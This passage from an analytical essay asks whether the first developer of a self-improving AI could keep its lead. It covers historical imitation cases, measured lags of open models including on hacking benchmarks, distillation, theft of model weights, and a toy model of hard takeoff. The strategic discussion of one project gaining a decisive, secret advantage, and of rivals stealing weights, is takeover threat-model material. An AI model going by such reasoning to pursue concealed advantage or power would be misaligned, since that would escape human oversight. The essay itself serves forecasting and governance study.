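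GNU's volunteers also used Unix to build its replacement. Similarly, if a company sold access to a general AI, customers could use the AI to help build a competitor. The company could avoid this by keeping the AI for its own use.

### The atomic bomb

The United States tested the first atomic bomb on 16 July 1945, and the Soviet Union tested its own on 29 August 1949, just over four years later. Nobody could buy an American bomb and take it apart, and no company sold plutonium. The bomb is therefore a harder test than the computer of the rule that technologies escape their first owners, and a closer parallel to an AI that its owner keeps secret.

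Spies helped the Soviet bomb programme a good deal. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at Los Alamos, where the Americans designed the bomb, gave the Soviets a detailed description of the plutonium weapon, and their first bomb was close to a copy of it. Historians usually estimate that espionage saved them one or two years. Soviet physicists successfully tested a lighter and more powerful design of their own in September 1951, which fits that estimate, although they had also learned from building the copy.

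Even after it had the design, the Soviet Union had to make the plutonium. That took a large reactor and many tonnes of uranium, and the country was short of uranium in 1945. Soviet teams found about 100 tonnes of uranium compounds in Germany, and the physicist Yuli Khariton later said that this had saved about a year. The government also opened mines in East Germany and Czechoslovakia. The Soviet Union's first plutonium production reactor started up in June 1948, only fourteen months before the test.

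The United States had tried to block its rivals by controlling the uranium supply. From 1944 it worked with Britain to buy up the high-grade ore then known outside Soviet territory. General Leslie Groves, who ran the American bomb project, thought the Soviet Union might need as long as twenty years to build a bomb, partly because he believed it had so little high-grade ore. He underestimated how much the Soviet government would spend on mining low-grade ore.

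In June 1946 the American representative Bernard Baruch proposed to the United Nations that an international authority own or control every dangerous step in producing atomic energy, beginning with the uranium mines. Inspectors would look for violations, and no country could veto the punishment. The United States would give up its bombs once the system was working. The Soviet government wanted the Americans to destroy their bombs first. Under the Baruch Plan, the Soviet Union would have had to open its territory and stop its own work while the Americans still had the weapons and the knowledge of how to make them. In the final vote that December, ten of the twelve members of the UN's atomic energy commission supported the plan. The Soviet Union and Poland abstained, and the plan was never adopted.

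Some people also proposed using force. Groves wrote in early 1946 that if the United States were ruthlessly realistic, it would destroy any unfriendly country's capacity to make atomic weapons before that country became a threat. The philosopher Bertrand Russell argued for threatening the Soviet Union with war if it rejected international control, and the mathematician John von Neumann favoured attacking early. President Truman publicly rejected preventive war.

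Moral objections and exhaustion after the war were major reasons for this, but the monopoly was also weaker than it sounds. The United States had nine bombs in 1946 and thirteen in 1947, and a trained team needed about two days to assemble one. Military planners knew little about where the important Soviet nuclear sites were. In May 1949, a committee of officers under General Hubert Harmon studied a plan to drop 133 atomic bombs on 70 Soviet cities. It estimated that the attack would reduce Soviet industrial capacity by 30% to 40%, but would not by itself force a surrender or stop the Soviet army from advancing into western Europe.

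In the discussion under KatjaGrace's post, one reader thought that bombing Soviet cities in the first year could have given the United States world domination. Another replied that the Soviet Union had already recovered from losing most of its manufacturing and much of its army in 1941 and 1942. The Harmon committee's estimate supports the second reader, especially since the Americans had far fewer bombs in the first year than the plan required.

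American leaders also thought they had more time. In July 1949, the CIA gave mid-1953 as the most probable date for the first Soviet bomb. The Soviet Union tested one about eight weeks later. Some of the most public calls for preventive war came in 1950, after the American monopoly had ended. The first owner of a general AI could also overestimate how long its lead would last if its rivals worked in secret.

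### Measuring leaks and imitation

These famous cases may not be typical. In *Microeconomics of Technological Innovation*, the economist Edwin Mansfield describes a broader study he published with Mark Schwartz and Samuel Wagner in 1981. They collected figures on 48 new products from American firms in the chemical, drug, electronics and machinery industries. For each product, they compared the innovator's costs and development time with those of a company copying the product legally. Other firms had already copied 34 of the products. For the other 14, the researchers relied on the innovators' estimates.

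On average, imitation cost about 65% as much as the original innovation and took about 70% as long, but products varied widely. For half of them, imitation took either less than 40% of the original time or longer than the original. For about one product in seven, imitating was no cheaper than inventing, often because the innovator had practical know-how from years of work on related products. An AI developer's unpublished experience of what works in training might protect it in the same way.

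Patents offered limited protection. Rivals imitated 60% of the successful patented products within four years. The firms estimated that patents raised the cost of imitation by a median of 11%, and by about 30% for prescription drugs. They thought patents had delayed the first imitators by no more than a few months for about half of the innovations, and by four years or more for about 15%. In two cases a patent would have helped imitators, because the application would have revealed details that the innovator was keeping secret.

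In a 1985 study of 100 American firms, Mansfield also measured how quickly information leaks. Rivals usually learned of a decision to develop a new product or process within about 12 to 18 months. They usually had detailed information about a new product or process within about a year.

As a rough example of how these averages combine, suppose a company takes three years to develop a product. An imitator needs 70% of that, or about 25 months. If it learns of the project after 12 to 18 months and starts work at once, its version appears one to seven months after the original. If it waits until the original is on sale, it is about two years behind. The lag of one to seven months is probably too short, because an imitator that starts early has no finished product to study. But it explains how a competitor can appear almost as soon as the original goes on sale.

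*How Rapidly Does Science Leak Out?* counted citations and found slower diffusion. The most common lag was 3.3 years for science passing between firms and 4.8 years for technology. These figures can be consistent with Mansfield's, because a rival may hear about an invention within a year and still take several more to produce work that cites it.

### How long countries take to adopt

*An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (Comin and Hobijn 2010) studied how 15 technologies spread through 166 countries over two centuries, and found that countries adopted them an average of 45 years after their invention. This average includes poor countries and inventions such as the steamship, so it does not necessarily contradict the story of quick copying. In the paper's 2008 draft, the average was 47 years but the median was 35, so a minority of very slow cases raises the average. The results rest on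 836 of the 1,278 combinations of country and technology with enough data. Comin and Hobijn excluded the rest because the estimates were implausible or imprecise, including cases where the method implied that a country had adopted a technology more than ten years before its invention.

Newer technologies spread faster. In the draft, a technology invented ten years after another took 4.3 fewer years to reach the average country. Comin, Hobijn and Rovito, in *Five Facts You Need to Know About Technology Diffusion*, found that countries' levels of use converged three times as fast for technologies developed since 1925 as for earlier ones.

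Fink, Menéndez and Raffo, in *How Do New Technologies Diffuse?*, brought the data up to date in 2026 for the World Intellectual Property Organization. They covered 31 technologies in 139 countries and found an average lag of 41 years. Some of their results are:

| Technology | Year of invention | Average adoption lag |
|---|---|---|
| Steam and motor ships | 1788 | 119 years |
| Telephone | 1876 | 51 years |
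| Cars | 1885 | 39 years |
| Solar power | 1954 | 56 years |
| Personal computers | 1973 | 14 years |
| Internet | 1983 | 6 years |
| 4G mobile networks | 2009 | 2 years |

The trend is probably real but less steep than the table suggests. The data for 4G end in 2023, too early to show a lag of 40 years, and the average leaves out countries that have yet to adopt a technology. Solar power also shows that a recent invention can spread slowly if it is expensive at first.

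A more serious problem for judging the argument about AI is that these figures measure use. A country can have 4G everywhere but import all the equipment, and if its suppliers refused to sell it the next generation, it might be unable to make its own. If an AI owner rented its system to the whole world, adoption would be very high, but the owner would still have complete control of the technology. Mansfield's figures are better evidence about whether an owner can stay the only producer, though they describe ordinary products at established firms.

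Rivals that do their own research also have an advantage. Mansfield reports that countries which spend heavily on research in an industry tend to start producing that industry's new products early, even when someone else invented them. A technology's spread to the average country may therefore matter less to its first owner than its spread to two or three capable competitors.

### Races that nobody won

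In *Most Technologies Aren't Races* (Astral Codex Ten, 2023), Scott Alexander uses this history to criticise talk of an AI race. Thomas Edison perhaps won the race for electricity, and he got rich, but his descendants don't rule the world and every developed country has electricity. Karl Benz and Henry Ford did well out of cars, but Toyota and Tesla are equally important today. Alexander writes that if AI is like these technologies, a country that falls behind "can just steal the tech and catch up".

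He treats nuclear weapons as a special case because they are binary. A country without them has only ordinary bombs, while a country without stealth bombers just has slightly worse planes. AI is normally more like the bomber, since a country two years behind has somewhat worse AI. The exception is a hard takeoff, in which AI improves itself without limit after crossing some threshold. A country with a six-month lead could then gain fusion power and starships overnight.

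Alexander is sceptical of this scenario because AI research depends so much on compute. He also thinks nobody could keep control of an AI that rewrote itself many times in one night, so the winner of such a race would not benefit from winning. He complains that people inconsistently treat AI as an ordinary technology when they discuss safety, but as one that decides the fate of the world when they discuss delay.

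The complaint is fair, but his account of nuclear weapons is too simple. A small arsenal was more useful to the country trying to avoid domination than to the one that might have wanted to dominate. The thirteen bombs the United States had in 1947 gave it far less power over the Soviet Union than hundreds would have. In 1950 the Soviet Union had only about five bombs to the Americans' 300 or so, but even a few made attacking it much riskier.

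A reader in the comments at Astral Codex Ten objected that the earlier races did have winners. America led in cars from about 1900 until the 1960s, a period that included two world wars, and in the second the German army still relied heavily on horses. Others replied that Germany's real problems were a smaller industrial base and a shortage of oil. Germany had invented the car, since Benz was German, but gained little military advantage from being first. The objection shows that a lead in making and using a technology can matter a great deal. But that lead went to the country with the largest industry, and it didn't let America decide who else could have cars.

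Perhaps the best historical example of a decisive lead is the Spanish conquest of the Aztec and Inca empires, which came up in the discussion under KatjaGrace's post. Cortés and Pizarro each brought a few hundred men and defeated an empire of millions. Better weapons were only part of the reason, since disease and large numbers of local allies also contributed heavily. But Cortés needed only about two years, which was too little time for the Aztecs to learn to make steel and guns and breed enough horses to fight back on equal terms.

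### What made copying possible

The cases and the data suggest four conditions that helped imitators. The table compares them with a hard takeoff in which the first owner keeps its AI secret:

| Condition | IBM PC | Unix | Atomic bomb | AI in a hard takeoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buyers had the product | yes | yes | no | no, unless the owner releases it |
| Inputs were on open sale | yes | yes | no | yes, unless someone restricts chips |
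| Imitators had time before the copy became obsolete | yes | yes | yes | no |
| The owner was no better at research than its imitators | yes | yes | yes | no |

The Soviet bomb shows that imitators can succeed without the first two conditions if they have the other two. Spies made up for the missing product, and the government had enough money and forced labour to make up for the missing uranium market. Hard takeoff would remove the two conditions that were present in all three cases.

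An owner can withhold its AI from buyers at any speed of takeoff. Scherer (2015) notes that secrecy protects new processes better than new products, because a company can use a process without showing it to anyone. An AI that does research inside its owner's data centres works like a secret process. The owner could sell the results, such as new drugs or software, without selling the AI.

Even in a faster takeoff, competitors can keep using their chips and buying more unless the AI's owner or a government stops them. In this respect AI is more like the PC than the atomic bomb, although it is much harder for a competitor to make its own substitute for an advanced AI chip than it was for any part of IBM's PC.

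Hard takeoff most directly removes the time that rivals need to copy a technology. The first PC clone took ten months, which is very quick by historical standards. If a takeoff lasted four months, a rival that worked just as quickly would finish its copy six months after the takeoff ended. Scherer points out that imitators first need time to recognise that an innovation is worth copying, and this alone could take up much of the four months.

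Faster research gives the owner a further advantage. Suppose a new generation of AI normally takes 24 months to develop. At Mansfield's average of 70% of the original development time, a rival can copy it in about 17 months, before the next generation appears. If the owner's AI makes research eight times as fast, the median initial speed-up in Davidson and Houlden's simulation, the owner needs three months per generation, while the rival still works at the old pace. When the rival finishes its copy, the owner has produced five more generations and is well into the sixth.

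That calculation assumes the rival has no comparable AI of its own. If the rival also had an AI that made research eight times as fast, it would finish copying in about two months, again before the next generation appeared. Stealing the model's files could be even faster. Hard takeoff therefore removes the last condition only if the owner automates research well before its rivals and keeps them from stealing the model.

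## Measuring how far behind AI rivals are and how they catch up

The first owner's chance of automating research well before its rivals, and of keeping the results to itself, depends on how far apart AI developers are and how advances spread between them. In 2008, Hanson and Yudkowsky argued about how advances spread, when there was almost nothing to measure.

### Do improvements stay where they are made?

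Yudkowsky thought a project's improvements would mostly stay within that project, because differently built AIs would find it hard to exchange what they had learned. If two AIs see an apple for the first time, each forms its own concept of an apple and builds further ideas on it. Their thoughts are then in effect written in different languages, even if both run the same program. In 2008, nobody building a chess program could buy ready-made understanding from another AI. It was easier to give the new system examples and let it learn from scratch.

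Yudkowsky also expected improvements to an AI's own code to be equally hard to transfer. He thought an AI could change itself more easily than it could sell the change to an AI with a different design. In the posts he and Hanson later published together, Yudkowsky allowed that a new general algorithm might be worth selling. But the buyer would have to understand AI theory well enough to install it, and he thought a takeoff would already have begun by the time AIs were that good. He therefore expected each gain to make the next one easier within a single project.

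Hanson thought that a company as secretive as his imaginary UberTool would miss most of the small insights that good tools need. He also listed more than a dozen factors that affect how far the best competitor pulls ahead of the rest. These are the main ones:

| Factor | Effect on the leader's margin |
|---|---|
| Competitors have unequal resources | larger |
| Winning once makes it easier to win again | larger |
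| Quality depends on a few crucial design choices | larger |
| The first to seize a resource can cheaply defend it | larger |
| Competitors need supplies from one another | smaller |
| Information leaks | smaller |
| Competitors share standards, so leaks are easier to use | smaller |
| Competitors own shares in one another | smaller |

Yudkowsky accepted the list of factors but disagreed about which would matter most for AI. Hanson pointed out that one form of life seems to have eliminated every other form on Earth, whereas farming and industry had many winners. He attributed the difference mainly to information leaking more easily in farming and industry. He also expected AI designs to converge, as car designs did after early experiments with steam. Once competitors use roughly the same design, each can adopt the others' small improvements.

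Hanson was closer to the truth about design. Nearly all leading language models are transformers, a type of neural network that Google researchers described in a 2017 paper. An engineer who hears about a better way to train one transformer can often use it on another. Many of the improvements have also been small. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, has described GPT-4 as the result of hundreds of them.

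Yudkowsky was closer to the truth about what AIs learn. Developers usually train a large new model from scratch, because they can't extract a piece of knowledge from a competitor's model and insert it into their own. Averaging the parameters of two models can combine their abilities, but generally only if both started from the same parameters. He missed that a developer can train one model on text written by another, which can work even if the two represent an apple differently inside, because both write English.

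Advances therefore spread from today's leading projects mainly through people and text, and the owner of a general AI could restrict both. Its improvements might then stay inside the project even though rivals could easily use them. Yudkowsky would then be right about the outcome, but because of secrecy rather than incompatible designs.

### How far behind are open models?

Open-weight models are the easiest followers to measure, since anyone can download and test them. Epoch AI estimated their lag for the period from 1 January to 28 May 2026. It repeated the same steps for every day in that period:

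1. Find the best open-weight model available that day, as measured by the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI).
2. Look back for the most recent date when the best model of any kind was not clearly better than this one.
3. Count the days since that date.

Open models took an average of four months to plausibly catch up with an older leading model on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Because ECI scores are uncertain, Epoch AI resampled its benchmark results many times and recalculated the index each time. It counted an open model as having plausibly caught up if it beat the older leader in at least 5% of these samples. This is a generous rule, since the open model may well be the weaker of the two. When Epoch AI required the open model to have the higher score, the average rose to six months.

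For example, Kimi K2.6, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released on 20 April 2026, scored 151.6, above the 150.0 of OpenAI's GPT-5. GPT-5 was roughly level with the best available model until Google released Gemini 3 Pro, which scored 153.5, on 18 November 2025. By the stricter rule, which counts from that date, Kimi K2.6 was five months behind when it came out. The lag grows every day until a better open model appears, so it was more than six months by the end of May. If we count from GPT-5's release in August 2025, Kimi K2.6 was more than eight months behind on its release day.

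Epoch AI also measured the gap in points. The best open model was 8 points behind on average (90% confidence interval 7 to 11), which is about how far GPT-5 is behind GPT-5.5. According to Epoch AI, the best score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024. At that rate, 8 points is about seven months of progress, which is closer to the six-month figure than to the four-month one.

The gap seems to have widened slightly. Epoch AI previously found an average lag of three months, or about 7 points, from January 2023 to October 2025.

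Public benchmarks can also overstate how capable open models are. Developers can train their models on similar questions, and some of the actual questions may end up in the training data. Epoch AI says open models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, whose questions are secret, so its estimate of how far they lag may be too low.

We can measure this effect by dividing each benchmark's scale into steps of five percentage points and counting the months between the first closed model and the first open model to reach each step. For example, OpenAI's o1-preview reached several steps in September 2024 that R1, from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, reached in January 2025, a lag of about 4.3 months. By this method, open models in 2026 are 4 to 6 months behind on nine public benchmarks, but 8 to 10 months behind on eight private ones. On both sets, the lag was shortest around the release of R1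 and has grown since.

The longer figure, eight months, may overstate the lag. Testers often run open models through outside hosting companies to keep their questions secret, and a badly configured host can lower the models' scores. A few of the private benchmarks are also not entirely private. OpenAI has had access to some questions in one of them, which would make closed models look better than they are. Even so, eight months is more believable than four for work that no public test covers, because developers of closed models have more business customers and therefore get more feedback about such work.

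### Lags in hacking ability

Hacking matters more than most abilities here because an owner could use it against its rivals. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), measured the lag in two ways. AISI gave models 70 short tasks, each testing a particular skill, such as finding a weakness in a website. It also ran the models on "cyber ranges", simulated networks in which an AI has to plan and carry out a whole attack. One range has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours.

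| Open model | Short tasks | 32-step attack |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 (June 2026) | level with the best models from 4 months earlier | level with a model from just under 7 months earlier |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro (April 2026) | level with a model from 5 months earlier | worse than a model from 7 months earlier |

The open models did worse on the long attack. A general AI would need to do long projects on its own, so the lag on the ranges may be more relevant than the lag on the short tasks. But AISI considers the range results weaker evidence because it has only a few ranges and none of them has human defenders. In its 2025 tests, open models were 6 to 10 months behind, so the lag in hacking appears to have shrunk while the general lag grew.

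Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports a similar figure from October 2026. The best open model on a version of the ECI for hacking, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, scored as well as the best closed models had 6 to 7 months earlier. Open models were also about 7 months behind on a test of reasoning about furniture assembly, which suggests that the lag isn't limited to hacking.

A single benchmark can give a misleading picture of how far behind a rival is. In August, Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported that GLM-5.3 had scored 84.5% on CyberGym, a test of finding known vulnerabilities, ahead of Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. But GLM-5.3 was behind both on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn a vulnerability into a working attack.

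All these lags measure how long open models took to match older closed models, not how long they will take to match the newest ones. Some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI has measured came in April 2026, when it tested Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5. GLM-5.2 was level with models from before those jumps, and AISI warns that this result doesn't predict whether open models will make similar jumps. In July, a joint test by AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (UK AISI / CAISI, 2026), found that Moonshot AI's newer Kimi K3 was still significantly below the latest leading models. The Decoder reported that Kimi K3 had nevertheless overtaken GLM-5.2.

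A model that is months behind can still be very capable. Epoch AI reports that GLM-5.3 turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks on six versions, for about $1,000 each. Mozilla had published the fixes, but users hadn't yet received them. Open models are also often cheaper to run. At advertised prices, each attempt at AISI's long attack cost about $85 with Anthropic's Opus models, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro.

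### Gaps between closed developers

The first owner's nearest rival would probably be another company with a closed model. Epoch AI's scores show how often the lead has changed hands. OpenAI held it at the start of 2025, and then it changed hands at least six times in just over 11 months:

| Date | New leader | Score | Days in the lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 31 March 2025 | Google, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 144.6 | 16 |
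| 16 April 2025 | OpenAI, o3 | 147.1 | 216 |
| 18 November 2025 | Google, Gemini 3 Pro | 153.5 | 23 |
| 11 December 2025 | OpenAI, GPT-5.2 | 153.7 | 70 |
| 19 February 2026 | Google, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 156.6 | 14 |
| 5 March 2026 | OpenAI, GPT-5.4 Pro | 157.7 | still leading in late May |

Some of these leads are smaller than the uncertainty in the scores. GPT-5.2 beat Gemini 3 Pro by 0.3 points, about a week of progress at the recent rate, but each score is uncertain by several points, so the two companies were tied for most practical purposes.

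Other companies were close too. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 would have taken the lead on 5 February 2026 if OpenAI hadn't released a model the same day that scored 0.6 points higher. Meta's Muse Spark, released in April, scored 155.1, which the leaders had first passed about two months earlier.

These figures are evidence against the forecast in Anthropic's pitch deck that the companies with the best models of 2025 and 2026 would be too far ahead for anyone to catch. In the first half of 2026, at least three companies released models within about two months of each other. The forecast could still come true, because it was about later cycles.

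When Gemini 3 Pro came out, it was about 3.5 points ahead of GPT-5, or three months of progress. OpenAI took the lead back 23 days later with GPT-5.2. OpenAI is very unlikely to have done all the work on that model in 23 days, so it must have had most of it ready when Google appeared to be three months ahead. The released models therefore gave a misleading picture of where the two companies stood.

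### The lead that outsiders can't see

A company's best model is usually one it hasn't released. Outside testers can't measure that model, so every lag described above could be an underestimate. Interconnects, a newsletter about AI models, argues that a widely used public index doesn't represent the true frontier very well, and that open models are in a state of "perpetual catch-up".

An AI developer's lead can be months longer than it looks to outsiders, as it was with GPT-4. According to ChinaTalk, OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022, seven months before releasing it in March 2023. No open model had come close by November 2023, when OpenAI released an improved version called GPT-4 Turbo. Open developers were then at least eight months behind, measured from GPT-4's release, and at least 15 months behind, measured from the end of its training.

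Recent release dates suggest a shorter delay. OpenAI released GPT-5.2 in December 2025, GPT-5.3 Codex in February 2026, GPT-5.4 in March and GPT-5.5 in April, four to eight weeks apart. If the company usually has one or two finished models waiting, its hidden lead is one to four months. The number of waiting models is a guess, and the estimate would be wrong if OpenAI kept its best models for its own research and sold weaker ones.

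The GPT-4 delay and the recent release dates suggest that developers hold models back for roughly one to seven months before release. An open-weight developer that releases its models immediately and appears six months behind would then be 7 to 13 months behind. For two closed developers, only the difference between their delays matters. If the leader holds its models back for five months and the follower for two, the leader's true head start is three months longer than the release dates suggest.

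However, past delays are a poor guide to a hard takeoff. Companies have released models quickly because they wanted to sell them. A company whose AI was rapidly improving itself might make more money by using it in secret than by selling it. Axios reports that some American developers are slowing their releases because of security risks. If they continue, open models will appear to catch up partly because these developers are releasing new models more slowly.

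An unusually large jump at release could reveal that a company had been progressing faster in private. At 14 points a year, a developer that releases nothing for six months should next release a model about 7 points better. A gain of 20 points would suggest that its research had sped up. Outsiders would learn this only afterwards, and only if the company released the model, so regular tests of each developer's newest internal models would be much more useful.

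Hanson noted that if a takeoff took two years and became visible after one, the rest of the world might have a year to destroy the AI. Yudkowsky replied that keeping a project secret for two years is difficult but hardly unheard of. The Manhattan Project kept its secret from most of the world for about that long, although Soviet spies had infiltrated it. A four-month takeoff would be easier to hide from the public, but not necessarily from a government already spying on the company behind it.

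### Publication and staff moves

Closed developers used to publish much more of their research. In the ChinaTalk discussion, one speaker called it "closed-door research" that had become too valuable to share. Developers of open-weight models still publish a good deal, and closed developers can read it. The leaders therefore already get more help from others' publications than they give through their own.

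Automating research would make it easier for a company to stop publishing. Human scientists often want credit for their discoveries and may prefer an employer that lets them publish, but AIs that do research don't need to build a reputation. The leader could keep its AIs' discoveries secret while still learning from everyone else's papers. Its rivals could still learn from each other, but not from the project that was advancing fastest.

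Staff also take unpublished knowledge with them when they change jobs. An engineer who knows which training methods failed can save a new employer months of expensive experiments. California, where many of the leading American developers are based, does not enforce most agreements that stop employees from joining a competitor. In Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), Anson Ho considers talent as one way developers with little compute might keep up. The difference in compute can be large. In 2025, Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI (now Z.ai) combined.

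Carl Shulman, who contributed to the 2008 debate, described how this route might close. He used the example of software copies of human brains, but the reasoning also applies to AI. Once a project can run a copy of a skilled engineer for less than an engineer's wage, it no longer needs to hire outsiders or work with competitors. It can make as many copies of its best researchers as its hardware allows, without the risk that they will resign.

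Hanson objected that profits don't give a company a special advantage in research, since anyone with money can invest. Shulman answered that a dollar would buy far more research for the project with the cheap researchers than for anyone else. The economist James Miller accepted this but said a promising rival could borrow whatever it needed. Shulman replied that borrowing would work only if lenders trusted they would be repaid and the government didn't seize the technology. Shulman's point about the cost of research is convincing as long as the leader keeps its cheap researchers to itself. If the leader sold their labour, a rival could hire them with borrowed money.

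Some people would still have to supervise the AIs. If only a few dozen employees understood the main results, competitors would have fewer people to recruit, but each would be worth much more. These employees might also understand less than today's researchers do about why the methods worked, so one who left could tell a rival what had been achieved but might not be able to explain how to repeat it.

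### Distillation

Distillation usually works as follows:

1. The follower trains a capable base model of its own.
2. It sends the leader's model a large number of questions and tasks.
3. It keeps the good answers, including any reasoning or code that comes with them.
4. It trains its own model to produce similar answers.

The follower avoids much of the leader's trial and error but still needs a good base model. The investment firm Sequoia Capital argues that distillation shortens the expensive last stage of turning a strong base model into one near the frontier. It also credits Chinese developers with excellent researchers, substantial compute and good engineering. Sequoia invests in AI companies, so it has a stake in this dispute, but its division of credit is plausible.

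The leading companies say rivals distil their models on a large scale. In February 2026, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of having more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It said MiniMax moved nearly half of its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of the model's release. The same month, OpenAI told a committee of the US Congress that DeepSeek was still trying to copy its models. These are accusations by competitors, and outsiders can't check the records behind them.

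If each of those exchanges produced 2,000 tokens (words or parts of words), the three companies would have collected a total of 32 billion tokens. DeepSeek trained its V3 base model on almost 15 trillion, about 460 times as many. The copied answers could still be very valuable, because a model can learn from them how to do difficult tasks well, but they can't have replaced the rest of its training.

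Distillation also transfers some abilities better than others. The Decoder suggests this may explain why Kimi K3 did so much worse than American models at developing attacks. One possible reason is that followers can't copy answers that the original model refuses to give. If so, a leader could sell access to its AI and still partly protect its most dangerous skills from being copied.

An owner can close off distillation more completely than any other route to catching up. If nobody outside the company can use the AI, rivals can't collect its outputs and would have to use the last model the leader made public, or models from other companies. An owner that kept selling access could make distillation harder by checking customers' identities and looking for suspicious patterns of questions. Sequoia expects such measures to slow distillation but doubts they would stop state-backed efforts.

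### Theft of weights

A thief who copies a model's weights gets the whole model, including any abilities that its owner has hidden from customers. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at two bytes each, is two terabytes, which would take about four and a half hours to copy at one gigabit per second.

In 2024, the American research organisation RAND proposed five levels of security for model weights, based on the attackers that a developer should be able to stop:

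| Level | Attackers the developer can probably stop |
|---|---|
| 1 | amateurs |
| 2 | professionals looking for easy targets |
| 3 | criminal groups and disloyal employees |
| 4 | most operations by the most capable states |
| 5 | those states' highest-priority operations |

RAND thought that reaching level 5, the highest level, would take years and require help from national security agencies. Any government that expected a hard takeoff would make stealing the leading model a top priority, so an owner would probably need level 5 to keep its lead. Developers have sometimes failed to stop much weaker threats. In early 2023, Meta gave approved researchers access to the weights of its first LLaMA model, and within about a week someone had posted them publicly online.

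Automated research makes stealing a model's weights far more rewarding. Someone who steals the weights of today's models gets a product but not the team that built it. If the AI does the research, a thief with enough chips can have stolen copies continue that research at once. The owner's lead would then shrink to the age of the stolen weights. The thief would need to steal again to stay close, unless its copies improved as fast as the owner's.

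A developer that stole the leader's AI would still be limited by how many chips it had. With a tenth of the leader's compute, it could run only about a tenth as many copies of the AI and would have a tenth of the compute for experiments. It would probably fall behind again, though more slowly than a rival without such an AI.

Keeping the AI internal reduces the risk of theft but doesn't remove it. An owner that doesn't serve customers can keep the weights in fewer data centres and let fewer people near them. But the owner can't just lock the weights away, because to do research the AI has to run on many chips, write code and start experiments. The owner could use its AI to look for weaknesses in its own security, but rivals could use theirs to look for ways in.

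### Independent discovery

Companies with similar models, chips and training data often make the same discoveries at about the same time. OpenAI's o1-preview, released in September 2024, showed that a model could do much better if it learned to reason at length before answering. OpenAI kept most of the method secret, but four months later DeepSeek released R1, which worked in a similar way, and published a detailed account of how it had trained the model.

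This discovery wasn't wholly independent, because OpenAI had shown everyone that the approach was worth trying. An owner that kept its AI completely secret would deny its rivals even this clue, and they might keep working on inferior methods. But Google and OpenAI have quickly overtaken each other, which suggests that both already know what to work on next.

How quickly a rival can catch up through its own discoveries depends on when it automates its research. If it still relies on people, it will find only what the leader found long ago. If it automates research a few months after the leader, its discoveries will speed up too. It would then no longer depend on leaks, though those few months could still be decisive if the leader was improving quickly enough.

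## Working out what a head start is worth at each speed

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom compared the length of a takeoff with the lag between the first project and the second. If the takeoff is shorter than the lag, the first project finishes before the second begins, so only one project takes off at a time. To see how long such lags usually are, he listed the years in which states acquired several strategically important technologies. The first two states in each race were:

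| Technology | First | Second | Approximate gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fission bomb | United States, 1945 | Soviet Union, 1949 | 4 years |
| Fusion bomb | United States, 1952 | Soviet Union, 1953 | 9 months |
| Satellite launch | Soviet Union, 1957 | United States, 1958 | 4 months |
| Intercontinental missile | United States, 1959 | Soviet Union, 1960 | 1 year |
| Human spaceflight | Soviet Union, 1961 | United States, 1961 | 3 weeks |
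| Missile with several separately aimed warheads | United States, 1970 | Soviet Union, 1975 | 5 years |

Some of these gaps depend on what counts as success. The Soviet bomb of 1953 got most of its energy from fission, and the Soviet Union didn't test a true two-stage hydrogen bomb until November 1955, three years after the Americans. The first American in space made a 15-minute suborbital flight, and no American orbited the Earth until ten months after Yuri Gagarin did. KatjaGrace puts the usual gap at a few months to a few years.

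All of these gaps are longer than a takeoff of hours or days and shorter than one of decades. A takeoff of a few months is harder to judge. The leading AI companies have recently been only about two months apart, so a four-month takeoff at one company would overlap with a takeoff at another unless their unreleased models were much further apart.

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein point out that the lag also tends to be shorter when more projects are competing. If projects become ready to take off at random times during one year, the average lag between the first two is four months with two projects and two months with five.

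But one project can still end up far ahead when takeoffs overlap. Bostrom imagined a project that needs nine months to get from human level to crossover (when the AI does most of the improving) and three more months to reach strong superintelligence. When it finishes, a follower on the same schedule but six months behind is still three months short of crossover. The value of a head start therefore depends on how much the leader improves during the lag.

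### A worked example

Suppose two developers have the same number of chips and follow the same path, but one is four months behind. They keep everything secret, so neither learns from the other. AIs do all the research, and software quality initially grows at a rate that would double it every four months.

If growth stays exponential, k in the growth equation is zero and the leader stays one doubling ahead of the follower. It is still twice as capable after both have improved a thousandfold.

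If k is 0.25, growth accelerates and software quality follows S(t) = (1 − kgt)^(−1/k), where t is the time in months. To find the ratio after 12 months:

1. Doubling every four months means that g = ln 2 / 4, or about 0.173 a month.
2. Multiplying by k gives kg = 0.0433.
3. The leader's software quality is (1 − 0.0433 × 12)^(−4), or about 18.8.
4. The follower is where the leader was at month 8, so its software quality is (1 − 0.0433 × 8)^(−4), or about 5.5.
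5. The leader is therefore 18.8 / 5.5, or about 3.4, times as capable.

The same steps give the other months:

| Month | Leader's software | Follower's software | Ratio if k = 0.25 | Ratio if k = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.53 | 1.9 | 2 |
| 12 | 18.8 | 5.5 | 3.4 | 2 |
| 18 | 425 | 42 | 10 | 2 |
| 22 | 206,000 | 425 | 485 | 2 |

The follower stays four months behind throughout, so at month 22 it has the software that the leader had at month 18. But the leader's software doubled about nine times during those last four months, compared with about once during the first four. For any growth curve, the ratio of the leader's software to the follower's is 2^n, where n is the number of times the leader's software doubled during the most recent period as long as the lag.

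The ratio also grows with the lag. At month 18, it would be 3.8 instead of 10 for a follower two months behind, and 44 for one eight months behind.

These numbers are illustrative, and k = 0.25 is a generous choice. The medians that Davidson and Houlden used imply a k of about 0.05. At that value, with the same starting speed and a four-month lag, the leader would be only 2.3 times as capable as its rival after 22 months.

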